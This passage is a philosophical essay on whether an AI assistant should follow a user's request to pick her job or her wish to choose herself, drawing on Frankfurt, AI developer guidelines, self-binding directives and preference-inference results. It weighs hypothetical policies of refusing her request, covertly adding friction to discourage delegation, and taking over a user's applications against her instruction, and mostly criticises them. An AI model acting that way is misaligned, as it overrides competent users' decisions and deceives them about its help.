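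Mira's *immediate desires* are the specific outcomes she wants from the interaction, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Her request belongs here. Her *final goals* are the deeper motives behind the request. Anthropic's example is a user who asks Claude to fix one bug and presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. Mira's motives are probably a decent job and a free evening. Her wish may be deeper than either, but it didn't motivate the request and, if anything, was a reason not to make it. *Background desiderata* are unstated standards for a good response, such as staying in the same programming language. Mira stated her wish openly, and it isn't a standard for how the assistant should pick a job.

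Mira exercises her *autonomy* whether she delegates the decision or chooses a job herself. *Wellbeing* means giving weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. The wish might be relevant to her wellbeing, as evidence of what would be good for her rather than as something she wants. The constitution also tells Claude to find the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, but Mira's request is already clear, so Claude would still have to balance these considerations.

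The passage on reliance comes closer to her case. It gives three tests: whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection, whether they have expressed a desire to improve their own abilities, and whether Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. In Gabriel's terms, these are roughly an informed preference, an expressed desire and an interest. For most users, the three tests will give the same result. Anthropic's example of acceptable reliance is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn to write it, and that person sounds like a wholehearted delegator.

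The tests can disagree about Mira, and the passage doesn't rank them. In the version with the two earlier jobs, she would, on reflection, endorse her reliance, which favours doing as she asks. Yet her wish also comes close to a desire to improve her abilities. If Claude treated a wish for a different motive like a wish for a new skill, it would have reason to hesitate over a request that she would endorse after thought. If it kept the two apart, it would give no special weight to the one sentence that distinguishes her from the person who just wants the code.

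Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and says that supporting a person's growth is one sign of real care. A thoughtful reader could cite the warning to defend accepting the job offer, or cite the remark about growth to defend offering Mira some part in the choice.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, last updated on 29 October 2026. Besides being faithful to what people intend, the company's models are supposed to limit harm, be honest and open, support human agency and show care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants its model, now called GPT, to understand what people want and not just follow their words. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document, so what follows describes the behavior it is aiming for.

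The new version addresses reflection directly. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two ways a model can fail. It can follow instructions only literally or aim at immediate approval, or it can privately decide what someone "really" wants and so replace the person's judgment with its own. To avoid both, GPT should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or might recognise that the option that seems harder now better serves their deeper commitments. GPT may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

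The constitution differs in emphasis. Anthropic treats reliance as acceptable only if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude has to judge what the person would think. OpenAI wants GPT to help the user reflect and then leave the conclusion to them. In the version with the two earlier jobs, GPT couldn't simply conclude that Mira would drop her wish. It could ask how those jobs had come about, and she might work out the rest herself.

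The example of the harder option is close to Mira's case. GPT might remind her that she said she wished she wanted to choose, and ask whether she would like to compare the final two offers. Suppose she answers, "I know, and I still wish it, but please pick one." Her answer isn't a prediction, so the rule against acting on predicted decisions doesn't apply to it. She and GPT have also discussed the wish openly, so GPT wouldn't be privately deciding what she wants by giving it some weight. The passage mostly supports doing as she asks, since the request is the only thing she has decided. But it is mainly about wants that a user hasn't formed yet, and Mira already has her wish and has now repeated it.

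The value of human agency doesn't resolve this either. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) defines it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mira is clearly able to choose. Picking the job for her would carry out a choice she made, but it would also take away a chance to practise choosing. Someone who cares about agency could consider either effect more important.

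OpenAI settles conflicts more mechanically, through a chain of command. In the previous year's version (OpenAI, 2025), an instruction from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, so the company's rules come before a developer's and a developer's before a user's. When instructions of equal authority conflict, the one in the later message replaces the earlier one. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

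The chain of command is designed for conflicts between instructions, and Mira gave only one. Both of her sentences have a user's authority and came in the same message. If she sent "Actually, make me choose" an hour later, it would replace her request, but "I wish I wanted to choose" would not, because it isn't an instruction and doesn't contradict the request.

Memory makes the problem more common, since the wish and the request no longer have to appear in the same message. The 2026 version has new guidance on using earlier conversations to understand what people intend and prefer. By Mowshowitz's account, GPT should adjust to such context without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. Suppose Mira mentions her wish in March, then asks GPT in June to pick a job for her without repeating the wish. Under this guidance, GPT shouldn't use the March remark as a reason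 to refuse. It is less clear whether GPT should bring the remark up, since by June she may no longer have the wish, or may have left it out because she didn't want to hear about it again.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the Spec is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. It would be harder to write an answer for a user who asks the model to make a decision for her, says she wishes she wanted to make it herself, and asks again after a gentle reminder.

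## Which desire the assistant should follow

Suppose the assistant reminds Mira of her wish, and she replies that she still has it and would still like the assistant to pick a job. Suppose the assistant also knows that she has some desire to choose the job herself and a second-order volition to act on that desire, but is acting on her desire to hand over the choice. More questions would only annoy her, so the assistant has to act on what it knows.

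The assistant could follow Mira's request or her second-order volition. A third policy is to follow the volition only if she had made it an instruction beforehand, and a fourth is to do as she asks but let the volition shape how it helps. Each policy combines a claim about what Mira wants with a claim about who gets to decide, and people who disagree about her case may not notice which claim divides them. Numbered premises make this easier to see.

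### Follow the request

The case for doing as Mira asks doesn't depend on which of her desires is more truly hers.

1. Mira has authority over which job she takes, because she is competent and the choice affects only her.
2. A person with authority over a decision can exercise it by handing the decision to someone else.
3. Mira has handed this decision to the assistant, and her wish is not an instruction to do anything different.
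4. When a person's desires conflict, an outsider has no standing to settle the conflict by overruling what she decided.
5. So the assistant should choose the job.

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and non-alienation, which is having one's own values or deep commitments determine it. The two usually go together, but a weak-willed person can have one without the other. In one of his examples, a woman deeply committed to norms of sexual modesty wants to sleep with a man she is having a drink with. If he agrees, she has had the last word, though what happens may not fit her commitments. Enoch suggests that if the man declined solely because of her commitments, he might offend against her sovereignty.

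The man may also decline for reasons of his own, and a friend whom Mira asked to pick her job could decline because she was busy. The assistant has no such reasons, so it would be refusing for Mira's sake, which makes the refusal look paternalistic. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it limits someone's liberty or interferes with her decision-making, for her own good, and does so against her will, without her consent, or contrary to her values, preferences or desires. Refusing would fit one of Mira's desires, but it would go against her will in both the everyday sense and Frankfurt's, because the desire to delegate is the one that moves her. It would also interfere with her decision-making, even though she can still choose a job, because she had decided who should choose and the refusal blocks that decision.

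Premise 4 requires more than giving Mira's request a lot of weight. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll distinguishes treating someone's will as *substantively* decisive from treating it as *structurally* decisive. Mira's will is substantively decisive if it counts as one consideration about her good and outweighs the others. It is structurally decisive if it settles the matter because it is her will, whatever would be best for her. An assistant that picked the job because Mira is happier when she gets her way would have to refuse if it calculated that choosing for herself would make her happier still.

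Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, applies a similar idea to AI. A patient who knows he needs a treatment declines it because he fears the pain. Wright worries that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences over their whole lives would conclude that he "really" wants the treatment and push or manipulate him into it. A better AI would respect his will first, and only then help him overcome his fear.

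That patient is refusing something, however, and others can respect his refusal just by leaving him alone, whereas Mira is asking for help. Her authority over her career gives other people a reason not to interfere with it, but it doesn't oblige anyone to read job adverts for her. The assistant's duty has to come from its role as her agent, so the argument works for an assistant but might not work for her brother.

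The best objection is that an assistant that complies is taking a side too. In his lectures *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is at stake and begs them to stop. Schelling finds that he can't work out whether Ahab's life is worth the pain, and concludes that he is simply siding with the Ahab who wants to live. If the sailors had let go, they would have been siding with the Ahab who wants the pain to stop. By the same reasoning, an assistant that picks Mira's job sides with one of her desires against the other.

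The reply is that the assistant can affect which desire Mira acts on without judging which one she should act on. A bank clerk who hands over a customer's savings helps her act on her love of shoes instead of her thrift, but he would have taken a deposit just as readily. The assistant would likewise return the decision as soon as Mira asked for it.

This reply leaves a subtler bias, because some desires produce more requests than others. People may be more likely to message an assistant when they want to be rid of a task than when they wish they cared about it. After a year of following every request, the assistant would have favoured Mira's desire to delegate many times without ever deciding that it should take priority. She could correct this by asking for decisions back, but only if her weaker desire led her to ask.

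### Follow the second-order volition

1. The assistant should do what its principal intends.
2. What a person intends, in the sense that matters here, is what she stands behind, not just whatever moves her.
3. Her second-order volitions fix what she stands behind.
4. Mira has a second-order volition to act on her desire to choose her own job.
5. So the assistant should leave the choice to her, despite her request.

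Many people already treat their friends this way. Schelling says that when someone who is trying to quit begs for a cigarette, we may hand one over but feel guilty about it. Watson and others would dispute premise 3, but the argument has a problem even if the premise is true.

The reluctant decider makes every choice herself and wishes she could stop. She writes to the assistant, "Leave the applications to me. I wish I could let you do them." She has a second-order volition to act on her desire to let go. If we replace premise 4 with this volition and keep the other premises, it follows that the assistant should apply for jobs in her name and accept one, against her explicit instruction. The same reasoning led to what sounded like tactful restraint in Mira's case, but here it would let software take over a competent woman's email account because of something she wishes about herself.

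A defender might reply that doing something to a person is worse than declining to do something for her. That may be right, but it isn't one of the argument's premises. If it is added, then a person's instructions still matter when they conflict with her second-order volition, and Mira gave an instruction too. The defender could instead apply the argument only to people who want to want to decide for themselves. But then the order of the desire no longer matters, and the assistant is just promoting self-reliance. A developer may think self-reliance is worth promoting, but would have to defend that view openly.

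A better reply is that the reluctant decider wants to be moved by her own desire to let go. If the assistant takes the task away, she hasn't let go of anything, so her volition gives it no reason to take over. This reply spares her the takeover, but it also undermines the conclusion about Mira, who wants to be moved by her desire to choose. If the assistant refuses and Mira then picks a job, she will do so because somebody has to, not because she wants to choose. An assistant can't make a desire someone's will, even when it can bring about the action the desire aims at.

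So the argument either permits takeovers or gives the assistant no good reason to refuse Mira. It also leaves out how strong her desires are. Matija Franklin and colleagues say in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong first-order one. Mira might give up only a lunch hour to have her wish come true, but a month's salary to avoid the job search.

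The assistant may also have helped produce the wish. *Humans are not agents*, a short post on AI control, imagines a man who doesn't want to live past a hundred but will want, every year, to live one more. Whoever plans his schedule can introduce him to a philosopher who favours long-term preferences or to one who favours short-term ones, and the first he meets will convince him for good. The planner can't simply defer to the man's view of which preference should take priority, because the planner's choice will produce that view. Similarly, an assistant might strengthen Mira's wish by asking about her proudest decisions before starting the job search, or weaken it by asking about her favourite evenings.

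### Does a theory of free will tell us what we owe people?

Premises 2 and 3 borrow from Frankfurt, who was asking what it means for a person's will to be free, not what other people should do about it. Pomona College's course notes quote him as saying that a person whose will doesn't match her second-order volitions "feels its lack", meaning the lack of freedom. On this view, Mira lacks a kind of freedom, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to give it to her.

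A duty would require a further moral premise. One candidate is that a request has no authority if it comes from an unfree will. On the stricter test of freedom, which Stump applied to her superstitious lecturer, this would rule out far too many requests. Someone who orders dessert while wishing they were moved by a different desire has an unfree will by that test, but nobody thinks the waiter should refuse. Another candidate is that we should help people to have the will they want. This is more plausible, but we can often do so while still doing as the person asks.

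Enoch separates autonomy from free will and moral responsibility. He thinks a life could have the kind of autonomy that makes consent matter even if free will is an illusion, and that a person could be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life. The topics may turn out to be connected, but he says someone would have to show that they are, because using the word "autonomy" for both doesn't show it.

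### Follow an instruction given in advance

Mira could have made things easier by writing on Monday, "If I ask you at the weekend to pick a job for me, don't. I'll be tired, and I want to do this myself."

1. A person's authority over her own affairs includes authority over how others should treat some of her later requests.
2. If she foresees a request and tells the assistant beforehand to disregard it, her advance instruction outranks the request.
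3. A second-order volition that she has never turned into an instruction outranks nothing.
4. So the assistant should refuse Mira's request if she gave such an instruction, and otherwise do as she asks.

In the original case, Mira only expressed a wish, so the assistant would pick the job.

The model for this policy is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship onto their rocks. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he begged for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) writes that he likes to ask his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. They can't decide by sincerity, because he is sincere both times. But the earlier Ulysses foresaw that he might beg and gave orders about it, while the later one can only contradict those orders.

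Odysseus gave his order before he could hear the song. Schelling also considers people whose preferences alternate, such as someone who sets an alarm at night and refuses to get up in the morning. But on Saturday Mira has both desires at the same time. She could have written Monday's message only if her desire to choose had been the stronger one at least while she typed it. This policy therefore can't help an unwilling delegator whose preferred desire is never the stronger one.

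Some psychiatric patients have used a *self-binding directive*, a document in which they consent in advance to involuntary admission and treatment in circumstances they specify. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues explain in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (2023) that the directives suit conditions such as bipolar disorder, in which people in crisis may refuse treatment they would have accepted when well.

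Many people with bipolar disorder support self-binding directives. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a 2017 survey of 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis. The survey asked whether it was a good idea for people to state in advance that they want their care plan followed, even if they disagree with it once they are ill. Of the respondents, 77% said it definitely or probably was, 13% were neutral and 10% said it wasn't. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and 89% of those supporters cited distorted thinking when unwell. One said that authorising staff to detain them "gives back the power to me".

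Of the 65 people who rejected the idea and gave reasons, half raised practical problems, such as a document that no longer reflects what the person wants. Two in five said that their thinking when ill could still be valid, including one who described being happy and productive when manic. The sample may not be typical, because the survey went to a charity mailing list that included carers, and only about 6% of recipients completed a questionnaire. The question's wording may also have encouraged agreement, because it began with the remark that some people think such statements are a good idea. An earlier analysis of the same data, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found more interest in self-binding among people who had experienced compulsory treatment and among those who trusted mental health services.

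The law has changed slowly. The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008. Under its current law, an independent physician must confirm that the patient has mental capacity when writing one, and the document must say when treatment should begin and how long it may last. Legal authorisation can take more than four weeks, even though the directives are meant to get people treated early. A Dutch interview study, also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that few people have completed one and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of one. Scholten and colleagues say that patients in Germany can't instruct professionals to treat them involuntarily under conditions the patients set themselves.

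The *Mental Health Act 2025*, which covers England and Wales, received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Section 44 requires health bodies to tell people about "advance choice documents" and help them write one. These documents record people's decisions, wishes or feelings about future psychiatric care in case they later lack capacity. The section was not in force at Royal Assent, and NHS Providers' *The Mental Health Act 2025* (2026) gives a timetable of eight to ten years for phasing in the Act. There is still little evidence about how well binding directives work. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* reports a call for pilot projects with independent review and careful assessment of capacity.

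#### A lapse of capacity and a tiring Saturday

Even this support for self-binding doesn't extend easily to Mira. Scholten and colleagues describe mental capacity as the ability to make treatment decisions based on one's own fundamental values and preferences, and say that it would be impermissible to override a refusal from someone who has it. Most of the people in the bipolar survey seemed to agree. They described becoming unwell as a definite shift in their thinking, and Gergel and colleagues conclude that they saw lost capacity as the reason for a directive to take effect. Only 12 of the 565 worried about making sure that capacity really was impaired at that point. (Not every country draws the line there. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* notes that Swiss clinicians can override a psychiatric directive if the person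 meets the criteria for involuntary commitment, which don't include a lack of capacity.)

Mira goes through no such shift between Monday and Saturday. She is bored and tired, which makes the decision unpleasant, but she can still use her own values to make it. If the assistant read Monday's message back to her, she could explain why she wrote it and why she now wants to set it aside. She would also respond to new reasons, perhaps by taking the decision back if she heard that one employer was about to close. By contrast, someone in a severe manic episode might agree that a spending spree would ruin them but be unable to give that fact any weight.

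The objection to following Monday's instruction is therefore that Mira is competent on both days and Saturday's request is the current one. *Consent in flux* discusses people who agree to have a brain implant removed later and then want to keep it. It points out that advance medical directives generally don't bind a competent person who has changed her mind. Schelling similarly observes that American law wouldn't let him authorise a "fat farm" to hold him once he asked to leave. A promise normally needs a second party who can insist on it or waive it, so if Mira makes a promise to herself, she can release herself whenever she likes.

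One reply, from Standing and Lawlor in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, is that competence comes in degrees, so a person who is competent at both times may have been more competent when she wrote the instruction. This helps with severe illness, but three hours of job adverts probably don't change Mira's competence enough. *Reviving Ulysses contracts* (2003) appeals instead to planning. Mira's plans are useful to her only if they stay in force through some of her changes of mood.

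Franklin-Hall (2023), in *Binding the Self*, gives a more exact condition. A person can bind herself in this way only to the extent that her earlier will expresses the values she still holds better than her later will does. On this view, Monday's instruction gets no authority from having come first. If choosing her own work still matters to Mira on Saturday, and Monday's instruction expresses this better than her Saturday request does, the assistant has some reason to hold her to the instruction. It has no such reason if she has decided over the week that her evenings matter more. But to apply the condition, the assistant has to judge which message better expresses her values, and advance instructions were supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

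Self-binding can also go wrong in ways that Mira didn't foresee. Schelling worries about emergencies, new information and people who bind themselves under pressure. If Mira fell ill in the week her offers expired, she could lose all of them because of Monday's instruction. Her father might also have pressured her into writing it. Schelling also fears that the "wrong" self might bind the other one first. Suppose the reluctant decider, in a rare moment of boldness, writes, "You choose from now on. If I ask for the decision back, don't give it to me." By the premises above, the assistant should then refuse to let her make the decisions in her own job search, even when she demands to.

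A developer could accept instructions that return decisions to the user but not ones that withhold decisions from her. There is a reasonable argument for this difference, because wrongly refusing to choose leaves Mira free to ask someone else, while wrongly taking over her choices is hard to undo. But it adds a limit on the authority people can give away, and that limit doesn't follow from the idea that advance instructions outrank later requests.

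A short delay would avoid most of these problems. Schelling notes that the law guards against impulsive decisions mainly by making people wait. Mira could tell the assistant, "If I ask you at the weekend to pick a job, wait until Monday evening and ask me again." The assistant would then only have to check that her request had outlasted her mood. If she tried to cancel the delay on Saturday, the assistant would again have to choose between her earlier and later requests, but following the earlier one would only delay its help by two days.

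### Follow the request, but let the volition set the terms

Mira's request doesn't specify everything about how the assistant should help. Her second-order volition could be useful there.

1. Mira's request settles that the assistant chooses the job.
2. The request leaves open how it does this, including what it shows her and how easily she can take the task back.
3. Where a request leaves something open, the assistant should be guided by whatever else it knows she wants.
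4. Mira wants her desire to choose to be the one that moves her, and some ways of helping leave more room for that than others.
5. So the assistant should choose the job in a way that leaves room for her to start choosing.

The assistant might send her three lines on why it prefers the museum to the insurance firm. It could keep the other offers open as long as that was safe. On Wednesday it might tell her that it will accept the museum's offer at noon on Thursday unless she wants to take over. She doesn't have to read or answer any of this to get the job.

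This satisfies the request almost completely, as long as the messages are short and optional. A compulsory quiz about Mira's priorities would give her back the work she wanted to avoid. Even an optional note may make her feel guilty about not reading it.

It doesn't satisfy her second-order volition, which was to be moved by her desire to choose. At most, she now has a chance to act on that desire before Thursday and a better idea of what choosing involves. If she is an aspirant in Callard's sense, reading the assistant's reasons may be no more useful to her than reading concert reviews would be to someone trying to love music. Reading them might still help if she began to disagree with them.

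One could therefore object that the policy does little to satisfy the wish. A more serious objection is that the assistant could get its own way by setting conditions on its help. Franklin and colleagues describe how designers can discourage a behavior with *friction*, by making it slower or needlessly complicated. An assistant could refuse Mira's request without admitting it, by making delegation so tedious that she gave up and chose the job herself.

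To prevent this, the assistant should use only terms that Mira can see and switch off. If she writes, "Just tell me when it's done," her request also covers how the assistant should help, which leaves nothing to decide by consulting her volition. Defenders of the policy should accept this, because they claimed only that her volition should guide the assistant where she hasn't given it other directions.

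Schelling thought that a person's rival selves could rarely bargain with each other, because they are hardly ever present at the same time. Mira, however, has both desires on Saturday afternoon and can work out a compromise between them. The assistant can suggest an arrangement once, and she can accept it, change it or tell the assistant to stop suggesting it. Partly for this reason, the policy seems the best of the four for her, although it does less for her wish than she might hope.

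### The verdicts on five job-seekers

The table applies each policy to the five people from Frankfurt's scheme. "Choose" means that the assistant picks the job.

| Person | Follow the request | Follow the second-order volition | Follow the volition only if instructed in advance | Let the volition set the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholehearted delegator | Choose | Choose | Choose | Choose, with as little explanation as they like |
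| Unwilling delegator (Mira) | Choose | Leave the choice to her | Choose, unless she earlier said not to | Choose, but show her the reasons and let her take over |
| Wanton delegator | Choose | No verdict, because there is no volition to follow | Choose | Choose, on whatever terms are standard |
| Compulsive but willing delegator | Choose | Choose | Choose | Choose, with as little explanation as they like |
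| Reluctant decider | Leave the choice to her | Take over, against her instruction | Leave the choice to her, unless she earlier said to take over | Leave the choice to her, but offer to do one cover letter |

All four policies treat the compulsive but willing delegator like the wholehearted one. The usual idea of capacity supports this, because it concerns whether people can decide by their own values, and this person's request does fit their values. That is a reply to the objection that someone who couldn't have done otherwise might not be exercising authority at all. The compulsion would matter more if the assistant's makers had caused it.

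A developer's choice of policy makes almost no difference for the wholehearted delegator. The serious disagreements are about Mira and the reluctant decider, whose instructions conflict with the desires they want to have.

### Disagreements about the self and disagreements about authority

Some of these verdicts depend on which theory of identification is right. "Do what she stands behind" implies that the assistant should leave the job to Mira only if her second-order volition shows where she stands. On Watson's theory, or Arpaly and Schroeder's, she could stand behind the request instead, and the assistant should then choose. Watson's theory might also give a verdict on the wanton delegator, who could have values without second-order volitions.

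The argument for following the request is entirely about authority, so none of this affects it. Two people could agree that the desire to choose is more truly Mira's and still disagree about whether the assistant should act on it. In Enoch's terms, they would agree about which outcome fits her deep commitments but disagree about how much it matters that she has the last word, so a better theory of the self wouldn't settle their disagreement.

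The dispute about advance instructions also starts as one about authority, because it concerns whether a competent person can limit what she may ask for later. If Franklin-Hall is right, it becomes partly about which of her messages better expresses her values.

Perhaps neither desire is more truly Mira's than the other. Schelling discusses a patient who pleads for death at night and for life by day, and suggests that looking for the authentic self may be a mistake. Both selves can be authentic, and then the problem is how to deal fairly with two sets of needs. If Mira's desires are like this, the assistant can't use a theory of identification to choose between them, but it can still give most of its help to one and a little to the other.

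The policies also differ in what happens when the assistant misreads Mira's volition. If it lets the volition set the terms, a misreading leaves her with a note she has no use for. If it follows the volition, a misreading leads it to refuse a sincere request, or to accept a job for a woman who told it not to. An assistant that follows requests can't make this kind of mistake, because it needs to know only what the person asked for. The other policies require it to know something about what the person wants to want, which the message alone may not show, since four of the five people in the table could have sent the same one.

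## Why behavior alone does not show which desire is endorsed

The assistant can learn little about what Mira wants to want from a single message, but it might learn more from a long record of her choices. Suppose her job search lasts months and involves a hundred smaller decisions, such as whether to apply to the museum and which interview slot to take. Each time, she can decide for herself or press a button that leaves the decision to the assistant, and she presses the button 90 times.

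Economists and computer scientists have both developed methods for inferring preferences from records like this. Computer scientists call theirs *inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

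A driver's route is usually a fair guide to what the driver wants, because hardly anyone takes the motorway while wishing they preferred the coast road. Mira's clicks are harder to interpret, because she may click on something while wishing she preferred something else.

### Three explanations of ninety clicks

The standard model of choices that vary is the *logit* formula. It gives each option a number for how strongly the person is inclined toward it, and makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to e raised to that number. With two options, only the difference between the numbers matters. Mira delegates nine times for every time she decides herself, so her inclination to delegate exceeds her inclination to decide by the natural logarithm of nine, or about 2.2. This difference is her *log-odds* of delegating.

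Her record fixes the total of 2.2 but not what it consists of. Here are three possibilities.

- **Model A:** Mira values delegating at 2.2 and deciding at 0, and she acts on what she values. She is like the wholehearted delegator.
- **Model B:** She values deciding at 1 and delegating at 0, but she feels a pull of 3.2 toward delegating, perhaps because job adverts bore her. The pull minus the value of deciding is 2.2. She is like the unwilling delegator.
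- **Model C:** She values neither, and has a habit of pressing the button that is worth 2.2. She is like the wanton delegator.

("Values" is closer to Watson's vocabulary than to Frankfurt's. The arithmetic would be the same if the 1 in Model B measured the desire that Mira wants to be moved by.)

All three models predict that she will delegate 90% of the time. Observing another ten thousand choices would give a more precise estimate of that percentage, but it wouldn't favour any of the models. Someone who started out thinking Model A twice as likely as Model B should still think so afterwards.

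Changing the circumstances doesn't help much either. Suppose the assistant charged for each decision, and the fee reduced Mira's inclination to delegate by 1. Her log-odds would fall to 1.2 under every model, and she would delegate about 77% of the time. If she delegated less after a good night's sleep, a supporter of Model B could say that sleep weakens the pull, but a supporter of Model A could say that she values delegating more when she is tired, just as people value a chair more after a long walk.

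The record is compatible with several explanations of the ten decisions she made herself. According to Rawat and Rust, economists attribute such variation to things that the person can see and the observer can't, so perhaps ten of the adverts looked unusually interesting. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning tend instead to build a direct preference for mixing one's choices into their models. A supporter of Model B might say that the desire she values was stronger on those ten occasions.

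### Any goal fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this problem is general. They describe a person with three terms. Her *policy* is what she would do in every situation. Her *reward function* represents her goals by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Her *planner* is whatever turns those goals into behavior, including all her biases and habits. An observer who sees the policy has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

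Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the person's goals and always produces the observed behavior. With that planner, Mira's clicks are compatible with her wanting to delegate, wanting to decide, or wanting anything else. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows her policy perfectly, so more observation can't remove the problem.

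An assistant that doesn't know a person's goals could serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, she might have goals for which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

Scientists who face many theories that fit the data usually prefer the simplest. The more surprising part of the paper is that this doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the behavior by running one on the other, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

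- The person has no goals, and her planner just produces the behavior.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she does.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly bad at getting what she wants.

Each of these needs only a few extra lines of code. We can also take any sensible explanation and reverse both all of the person's goals and how her planner responds to them. The two changes cancel out, so her behavior stays the same. The reversed program is hardly any longer than the original, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

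Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the correct explanation of a person's behavior is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to draw on judgments about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even with the order in which people hear questions.

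Armstrong and Mindermann accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, and they limit their claim to languages in which basic operations are short. A language could be designed to express the correct explanation of Mira in a single character, but its designer would already have to know that explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that measures of simplicity that count how long a program takes to run don't solve the problem.

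In the small example, Models A and C each need one nonzero number, while Model B needs two. An assistant that preferred simpler models would therefore be biased against Model B for every user, and might never identify anyone as an unwilling delegator.

In physics, it hardly matters if two theories always make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, compares general relativity with a rival that makes the same predictions. No data will ever change their relative probability, but we could use either to make predictions. Models A and B also agree about what Mira will click, but the choice between them matters to an assistant trying to give her what she values. The assistant would leave the button alone under Model A and might offer to hide it under Model B.

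### What the theorem leaves possible

Mira's policy includes what she would type as well as what she would click, so the theorem also applies to the sentence about her wish. Her planner could be one that makes her write such things out of politeness. We would normally dismiss this possibility, because we assume that people who volunteer such remarks about themselves usually mean them. That assumption is sensible, but we couldn't have established it by observing behavior without making another assumption of the same kind.

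Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often reach the same judgments. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions they didn't derive from observation alone. So an assistant may well be able to tell what Mira wants, but only if its developers give it such assumptions or train it in a way that lets it absorb them.

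Developers can easily substitute their own views for users' views without noticing. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1960s system called "Do What I Mean". Warren Teitelman designed it to correct users' errors instead of carrying out mistaken instructions literally. Critics said that in practice it did what Teitelman meant.

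The assistant might learn more about what Mira wants by looking at how she chooses, not just what she chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to charm him by letting him win. If we could read the program she follows, we might find that it estimates her chances from the cards, which would suggest she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls when she is likely to lose, she probably wants to charm him. But we can draw these conclusions only if we know what the parts of the program stand for.

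An assistant has much cruder evidence about how Mira chooses. It might record that she opened an advert, spent four minutes on the page and pressed the button. That record doesn't show whether she spent the four minutes torn between two desires or on the phone with her brother.

### Choosing which options to have

Letting Mira choose which options she will have later provides more informative evidence. Economists call a set of future options a *menu*. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, illustrate this with someone trying to eat fewer calories. At the table, this person orders the same rich food as someone who simply enjoys it, but only the person trying to cut down would avoid restaurants that serve it.

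Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, give a formula for the value of a menu:

value of menu = max(u + v) − max(v)

Each maximum is over the options on the menu. The number u is how good an option would be if the person were committed to it, and v is how tempting it is. She later picks the option with the highest u + v. She gets the u of that option, minus a penalty for resisting anything more tempting.

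In Model B, deciding has a u of 1 and a v of 0, while delegating has a u of 0 and a v of 3.2. If "decide" is the only option, the menu is worth 1 + 0 − 0, or 1. If she can also delegate, the highest total and the strongest temptation are both 3.2, so the menu is worth 0. She would therefore remove the button if she could. The table gives the results for all three models, treating the habit in Model C as a temptation.

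| Model | "Decide" only | "Decide or delegate" | What Mira does with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she values delegating | 0 | 2.2 | Keeps it |
| B: she values deciding but feels a pull | 1 | 0 | Removes it |
| C: she has a habit | 0 | 0 | Doesn't mind either way |

One choice about the menu thus separates models that ten thousand clicks couldn't. (The formula leaves out chance, so taken literally it implies that Mira always delegates in all three models. If we add the logit formula's random variation as shifts in her tastes, the longer menu is worth about 0.1 more in each model. That doesn't change her choice in Model A or B, and gives her a slight reason to keep the button in Model C.)

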